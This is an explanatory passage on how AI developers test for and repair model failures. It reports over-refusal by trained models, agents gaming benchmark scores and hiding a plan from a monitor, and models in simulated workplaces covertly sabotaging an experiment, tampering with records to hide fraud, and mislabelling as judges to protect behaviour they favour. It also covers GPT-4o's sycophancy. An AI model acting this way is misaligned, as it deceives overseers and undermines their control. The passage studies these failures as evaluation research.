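| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
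| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winning method. For deception, the two were too close to tell apart. A bottom-ranked method slightly improved every deception benchmark, but in the audit it made the model more deceptive than it had been without training.

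Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may be unable to produce further general improvement, or the small models may be close to their best possible behaviour. Audit results may also improve by a similar amount each time the score rises by the same proportion, which would look like a plateau on a chart with a linear scale. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations. None of them implies that the agents should have stopped halfway, since the winning methods were no worse than the middle ones, but most of the later rise in the score brought little improvement in the audit.

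Two further runs show that a method's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its audit result. The agents had mostly been reusing well-known techniques, so Chen and colleagues required them to propose more original ones. For sycophancy, the best original method closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the usual approach, but it did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two methods tied at 41%, but the original one was far safer in the audit. A developer using only the benchmarks would have chosen the worse method for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer either for power seeking.

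### Instruction-following

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten runs, and maths scores did so in seven, although the repair for reward hacking lowered the maths score by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs. In the runs on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, they fell by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points. The instruction-following test contains 200 requests with checkable conditions, such as a required format, so a 12-point drop means the model failed 24 more of them.

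These methods passed the check because it compares the confidence intervals of the original and trained models and rejects a method only if the intervals do not overlap. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with so few questions, a method fails only if the score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. They say the check can rule out a collapse but cannot certify that the model's abilities are unchanged.

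The check is also more lenient than it needs to be. When two intervals have similar widths, a drop must be about 1.4 times larger to keep them from overlapping than to be flagged by a direct test of the difference. With the same questions, a direct test would have flagged drops of more than about 8 or 9 points, including the five largest. It would also have wrongly rejected more harmless methods, so Chen and colleagues had some reason to be cautious. But ten drops in ten runs are about as unlikely to be luck as ten successes on the held-out benchmarks, although the runs are not fully independent because some started from the same model.

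One agent working on deception identified a likely cause. The repair teaches a model to stay truthful even if the user ends a question with something like a bribe. A model could easily learn to ignore *anything* at the end of a question, including a reasonable formatting request. The agent added training examples to prevent this, but the winning method for deception was still among the five with the largest drops.

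### Ten failures at once

In two larger experiments, Chen and colleagues scored ten failures together. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, both much larger than the models in the main runs. The ten failures differed somewhat from those in the main runs and included self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance. Petri was now the target instrument, with 548 adversarial conversations for each version of the model.

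The score again rewarded improvement across many failures. It was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on the failures that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten failures that improved. Closing 50% of the headroom on only one failure would score 5, while closing 20% on all ten would score 20.

Chen and colleagues also anticipated that a model could score well without becoming safer, for instance by producing gibberish, which gives the judge nothing to flag. They therefore rejected any version that had become less coherent, more aware of being tested or significantly worse on any of the ten failures, as well as any that over-refused more than the original model.

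The ten failures were fairly easy to reduce together. On GLM-4-32B, 116 of the 340 scored versions improved on all ten, as did 141 of 227 on Qwen2.5-72B. Small setbacks were common, and 135 of the GLM versions became somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. But only two GLM versions and no Qwen versions became significantly worse on any failure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the failures were more like complements than substitutes. The same audit and judge model measured all ten, so an error that favoured one kind of answer could have raised several scores at once.

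Reducing the ten failures as a group conflicted with keeping the model willing to help. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 GLM versions, 69 of which over-refused. They rejected 63 of these for over-refusal alone. The table compares the best version they accepted with the highest-scoring one they rejected.

| GLM-4-32B | Best accepted | Best rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Harmful requests, headroom closed | 9% | 43% |
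| Self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |
| Misinformation | 12% | 18% |
| Child safety | 38% | 31% |
| Over-refusal, rated from 1 (best) to 10 | 1.05 | 1.87 |

If nobody had measured over-refusal, the agents would have delivered the version on the right. Its safety score was more than twice as high, and it did better on nine of the ten failures. The developer would have had no reason to suspect a problem until users complained.

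The rating of 1.87 is an average over all the conversations, so it could include some serious over-refusals. A model would get that average if it refused an entirely harmless request in about one conversation in ten and behaved perfectly in the rest. If its refusals were milder cases of excessive caution, rated 5, they would have to occur in more than one conversation in five. The rate in ordinary use could be different, because Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations as the ten failures. A separate set of everyday requests would better indicate what users would notice.

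The accepted version passed only because its confidence interval just touched that of the original model, which was rated 1.01. On Qwen2.5-72B, the winner scored 38.7 and passed by 0.001. Such narrow margins are to be expected when agents search hard for the highest score that a check allows. Luck probably also raised the winner's score a little, as with the best of 150 candidates.

The single-benchmark experiments on jailbreaks showed the same pattern. On one benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for over-refusal achieved 80% of the possible improvement, compared with 29% for those they accepted. On another, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

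Over-refusal was a known failure, but the same search would have exploited any other easy way to raise the score that nobody had thought to check. Chen and colleagues do not believe that 21.6 is the best possible result without more refusals, since it is only what the search had reached when it ended after a week.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model close to release, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

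Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The comparison favors the agent, because the agent chose its dataset using the same audit that Anthropic used to compare the two models. The production training also had to address failures that the audit does not cover. Chen and colleagues say the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. But it suggests that a developer could nearly match a released model's score on ten known failures with very little data, which makes the score less informative about whatever else the longer training achieved.

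### Cheating and the limits of checking

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores improperly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review all 1,601 methods and the agents' reasoning, and it flagged 39 methods (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or hidden a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored higher by luck, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

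The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the reviewer noticed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents found less obvious shortcuts. In maths, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

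*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), published before the August study, makes a more general criticism. If people approve or reject an agent's work, optimisation will leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems that share data and training methods may also make similar mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

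Chen and colleagues reply that they used a benchmark to determine whether a repair worked, so no fallible person had to judge it. This answers part of the criticism, but people still chose the benchmarks and decided how large a drop in ability would count, and the losses in instruction-following occurred where the check could not detect them. The problem of undetected losses also applies to the audits, in which one Claude model judged repairs that another had designed. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other groups could repeat the audits with a model from a different company as the judge.

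### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no score to raise when a failure has no benchmark, and that failures too minor to measure in weaker models could become dangerous in stronger ones. Anthropic also mentions that the study did not measure political bias.

Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to fill such gaps. Researchers could train a model to predict a new system's failures from its training and the failures of earlier versions. They could find better ways to estimate how often very rare failures happen, so that agents could work on reducing them. They could also build a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

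*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that Anthropic released in March 2026. The agent starts with a single example of bad behaviour, guesses what triggered it, writes questions to test the guess and uses the results to make further guesses. For every harmful question it also writes a harmless one that looks similar, so it measures over-refusal from the start. It then trains the model on most of these questions and keeps those least similar to the rest for a final test. The aim is to bring the failure rate below 5% and lose no more than one percentage point on general abilities, while refusing as few of the harmless questions as possible.

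The researchers tested A3 on sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. On A3's own final test for sycophancy, the model's failure rate fell to 5.3%, and it was overly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless questions. On an outside benchmark, sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%, a 38% reduction. The model's score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 46% to 70%, which is 45% of the possible improvement. Its general abilities barely changed. The outside sycophancy benchmark may be harder than A3's own test, but the difference between the two results is a reason not to rely on tests that an agent has written for itself.

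A3 did less well with Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost other skills during training. To protect those skills, the agent devoted 85% of the training to ordinary data, and sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama the settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%.

With a tool like A3, a developer can start fixing a failure without a finished benchmark, but a person or an auditing tool still has to find the first example of that failure.

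## Failures found in released models that no test had tracked

Users often find the first example of a failure, because they use a released model in far more situations than its developer can test. Developers are most likely to build a test for a failure that is common, appears quickly, is easy to grade or has already attracted publicity.

### Why some failures have no test

Jailbreaks are easy to test for because a tester can send a harmful request and usually tell from a single answer whether the model complied. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests that could block a launch in the spring of 2025 mostly covered failures of this kind, in which a malicious user causes direct harm. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a release.

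Rare failures are harder to test for. If a failure occurs in one answer out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in a test of 1,000 random questions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The same failure can still reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them asked one question a week, about 50,000 would encounter the failure every week. Developers can write questions that are likely to provoke a rare failure, as OpenAI did for conversations with people in distress, but only if they already know which failure to look for.

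Other failures appear only during long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for such tasks, then paused access after they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Tests of this kind are slow to run. A thousand two-day tasks take more than five years of running time, compared with about 17 hours for a thousand one-minute chats, although a developer can run many at once.

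A well-known failure can go untested for a long time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2023, found that AI assistants often gave inaccurate answers that appealed to users, and suggested that human feedback contributed to this. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no test for it in its release process.

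Before developers can routinely test for a newly noticed failure, somebody has to define it, collect examples, build a reliable grader and decide what score should stop a release. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance in the spring of 2025 but didn't add it to its standard tests until later that year.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The changes in the update included better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

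Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause harm when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while each of three new signals scores it 1.5 points above. If the developer adds one new signal with 15% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores about 0.6 points higher overall. If the developer adds all three, each with 15%, the main reward has only 55% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores about 0.1 points higher.

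OpenAI did test the combined update. It generally did well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

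The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The expert testers' impressions were closer to a measure kept out of training, although nobody had quantified them.

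By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' impressions. A sycophancy test mainly guards against a repeat of the same failure. Giving testers' doubts more weight could help with unfamiliar failures, but the company may find that promise hard to keep when the doubts are vague and the test results are good.

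### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch.

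This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often in its responses as in the rest. The reward meant to encourage this personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

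The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. During training, creature words became more common in answers given with the Nerdy instructions, and they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. OpenAI suggests that later training reinforced the spread, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples. Retraining a model without the suspect reward would test this explanation more directly, but the habit's concentration in one personality and its similar rise elsewhere are good evidence for it.

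OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI instructed its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

Overusing the word "goblin" does little harm, but the case shows that a failure can go untracked even when measuring it is as easy as counting a word. Somebody first had to think of counting that word, and OpenAI then took several more months to find the reward that caused the overuse.

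### An open-ended search in the summer of 2026

Researchers can also look for new failures. After Anthropic had largely trained away the blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues studied, Lynch and colleagues searched for other ways in which AI agents might misbehave. They invented workplaces where a failure would matter, simulated them with Petri and read the transcripts by hand. They report four kinds of failure.

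- Covert sabotage: a research agent secretly interferes with an experiment to which it objects.
- Assisting fraud: an agent helps a company founder hide a suspicious payment from his investors.
- Motivated mislabelling: a model acting as a judge gives a wrong label because the right one would help train away behaviour it approves of.
- Coaching a whistleblower: an agent that cannot contact outsiders itself helps a hesitant employee to disclose confidential information.

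To estimate how often sabotage occurs, Lynch and colleagues ran one scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. In the scenario, the model worked on a fictional safety project whose leader had decided to go ahead with an experiment despite the model's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models showed no covert sabotage in their 200 runs, but they openly overrode the leader's decision in 70.

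These results show that the behaviour recurs, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in general. With only 20 runs, Gemini's rate of covert sabotage in this one scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases could still have a rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another version might have provoked other models more. All the runs were simulations, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 that the situation might be a test.

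The models ranked very differently in a second scenario, about the fraudulent founder. The table shows how often each of five of the models misbehaved, out of 20 runs.

| Model | Intervened without authorisation in the experiment | Tampered with records to hide the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 |

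Grok 4.3 did well in the first scenario and badly in the second, perhaps because it tends to follow instructions. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested only one of these scenarios could choose the wrong model or the wrong repair. Opus 4.7's results suggest that a model can avoid both failures, at least in these two simulations.

The mislabelling result matters for testing because judge models produce many of the scores developers rely on. Lynch and colleagues asked judge models whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The right answer was always no, because the other model had refused, for example, to help with mass surveillance. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that a "no" would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, but only 3.3% of the time when told that a "yes" would be used that way.

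Judges from other companies erred much less often, but all the transcripts involved refusals by a Claude model on issues that Claude models tend to care about. Stricter definitions and an explicit option to decline both reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Leaving out the explanation of what the labels were for also helped, lowering Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 27.8%.

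Coaching a whistleblower proved too hard to grade automatically. In the clearest case, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. After its managers told it to drop the matter, it gave a junior researcher evidence and helped her word a message to people outside the company. It also told her repeatedly that she did not have to act. Most of these steps look reasonable on their own, so a judge model has no single action to flag.

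Lynch and colleagues therefore counted only cases in which a model itself sent confidential information to outsiders. By that measure, Opus 4.5 had no failures in 20 runs. They had also revised the scenario since the original case, which partly explains the zero. A reader who saw only the count would not know that the main example of the problem came from this model.

### Searching for kinds of question

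Reading transcripts by hand is slow, and other researchers have tried to automate the search. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, look for categories of ordinary questions that lead a model to misbehave. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and many automated methods do this by finding one precisely worded prompt that no real user is likely to type. But a category such as "questions in Chinese about family roles" covers many questions that people might ask.

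Rahn and colleagues started with 1.4 million real questions and had a Claude model describe each one by ten attributes, such as its topic, tone and format. They used these descriptions to train one model that proposes categories and another that writes realistic questions within a category. A third model scores how badly an answer violates a principle, such as not being sexist. A category's score is the average over 16 questions.

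They then searched for high-scoring categories in two ways. One used reinforcement learning to improve the model that proposes categories. The other repeatedly asked a strong model what the highest-scoring questions so far had in common, then tried new questions with some of the same attributes. With about 100,000 questions per search, both methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did.

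Some of the findings would be hard to guess. GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended illegal weapons and other contraband when users asked for a list of prison survival items. Llama-3.1-8B predicted that AI would rule humanity when users asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and other crimes when users asked for short business ideas for the unofficial but legal grey market in cars.

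If one question in 100,000 falls into a bad category and the model fails on half of those, the overall failure rate is one in 200,000. A test of 1,000 random questions then has only a 0.5% chance of including a failure. A tester who knows the category needs only a few questions to find a failure.

The method requires somebody to name the principle first and train a model to score violations of it. It can therefore find unexpected situations where a known kind of failure occurs, but it would not have found the goblins. Rahn and colleagues also compared the search methods using the same scores that the methods were designed to raise, so some of the advantage over random sampling may reflect errors in the scoring model. Many high-scoring categories looked like attempts to jailbreak the model, and the researchers needed an extra filter to find innocent questions like those about prison.

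### Reading and replaying real conversations

Developers can also look for failures in users' past conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then consider whether the model had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

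In one example, a user felt an earthquake and asked where it had been centred. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named the wrong earthquake and kept answering that there had been no recent one in the user's area. In another, a user described a spreadsheet task ambiguously and received code that deleted whole rows without warning. The judges also noticed a model that ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it, though any one of those offers would have been harmless.

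A user's worsening mood is only a rough guide to which conversations contain violations. If 5% of conversations show it and they are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they include less than 10% of all the conversations with violations. Searching by mood is especially likely to miss sycophancy, because people often enjoy it.

Reviewing conversations also finds failures only after they have reached users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to find them earlier. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. AI graders then estimate how often known failures occur and look for new ones. Handwritten tests tend to reflect failures that staff have already seen or imagined, while a large random sample of conversations covers what people actually do.

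Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used this method to predict the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were about tenfold. The method was better than OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts at predicting which failures would become much more or less common. The models also seemed unable to tell replayed conversations from real ones, which reduces evaluation awareness.

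OpenAI found only one new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed for the study. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The company says that replaying earlier conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single success that was established in hindsight.

Replays cannot reliably measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one case. OpenAI regenerates only one answer in each conversation, so a failure that builds up over a long exchange may not appear. The graders also have to recognise that something is wrong. A replay with GPT-5.1 would probably have contained many mentions of goblins, but a grader looking for dishonesty or harm might have ignored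 them.

Outside auditors can't access a company's private conversations. OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a separate post about this experiment, OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures as current private ones. Outsiders can still use WildChat for a rough check of a company's figures.

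### When each finding becomes a training target

All these methods produce examples that a developer can train on. Rahn and colleagues suggest using their categories to generate new safety data, though they have not tried it. If developers fix what each search finds, later searches will find fewer failures, but many may remain.

In an invented example, a model has 100 failure modes. Each round of searching finds half of the remaining failures that are easy to find, but only 5% of those that are hard to find. The developer fully fixes each one it finds, and no new failures appear.

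| Round | Failure modes found | Easy ones left | Hard ones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 38 |
| 2 | 17 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 34 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 33 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 31 |

Findings per round fall by almost 90%, while the number of remaining failure modes falls by only two thirds. The work is worthwhile because it removes most of the failure modes, but the developer could easily take the shrinking list of findings as evidence that almost none remain.

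Real repairs may also be incomplete. If OpenAI had only penalised the word "goblin", it would have missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons it found in the same investigation. Removing the reward that favoured them all was a better repair, but OpenAI could do this only because it had found the cause. Developers who turn the summer 2026 scenarios into training data face a similar choice. Making an agent more obedient might be the easiest way to stop it from overriding its managers, but could also make it more willing to help the fraudulent founder.

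It is unclear whether training against blackmail caused the new failures in those scenarios. To find out, researchers would have to run the same scenarios on copies of a model with and without that training. Lynch and colleagues instead compared finished models that differ in many ways. They want researchers to build fixed, shared versions of the scenarios, which would make such comparisons easier but would also give developers something new to train against.

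Successful training against a failure also makes the remaining cases harder to study. OpenAI trained its o3 model against scheming and reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, but a few serious failures remained. A tester would have seen a covert action about once in every eight runs before the training and about once in every 250 afterwards.

Developers can limit these problems by not training on everything they find. They can hold back a few scenarios from each search, or repeat the whole search after a repair instead of rerunning the old examples. Sheahan says that OpenAI uses users' moods only to decide which conversations to examine, and does not train models to improve those moods. A model trained that way could learn to keep people cheerful rather than tell them the truth, much as GPT-4o did when OpenAI rewarded it for users' approval.

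Researchers can also estimate how much a search misses by planting failures for it to find. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours. If an auditing method finds the planted behaviour in 40 of the 56, a developer can judge roughly how much to trust the method when it finds nothing in another model. That judgement will be too optimistic if accidental failures are harder to find than planted ones.
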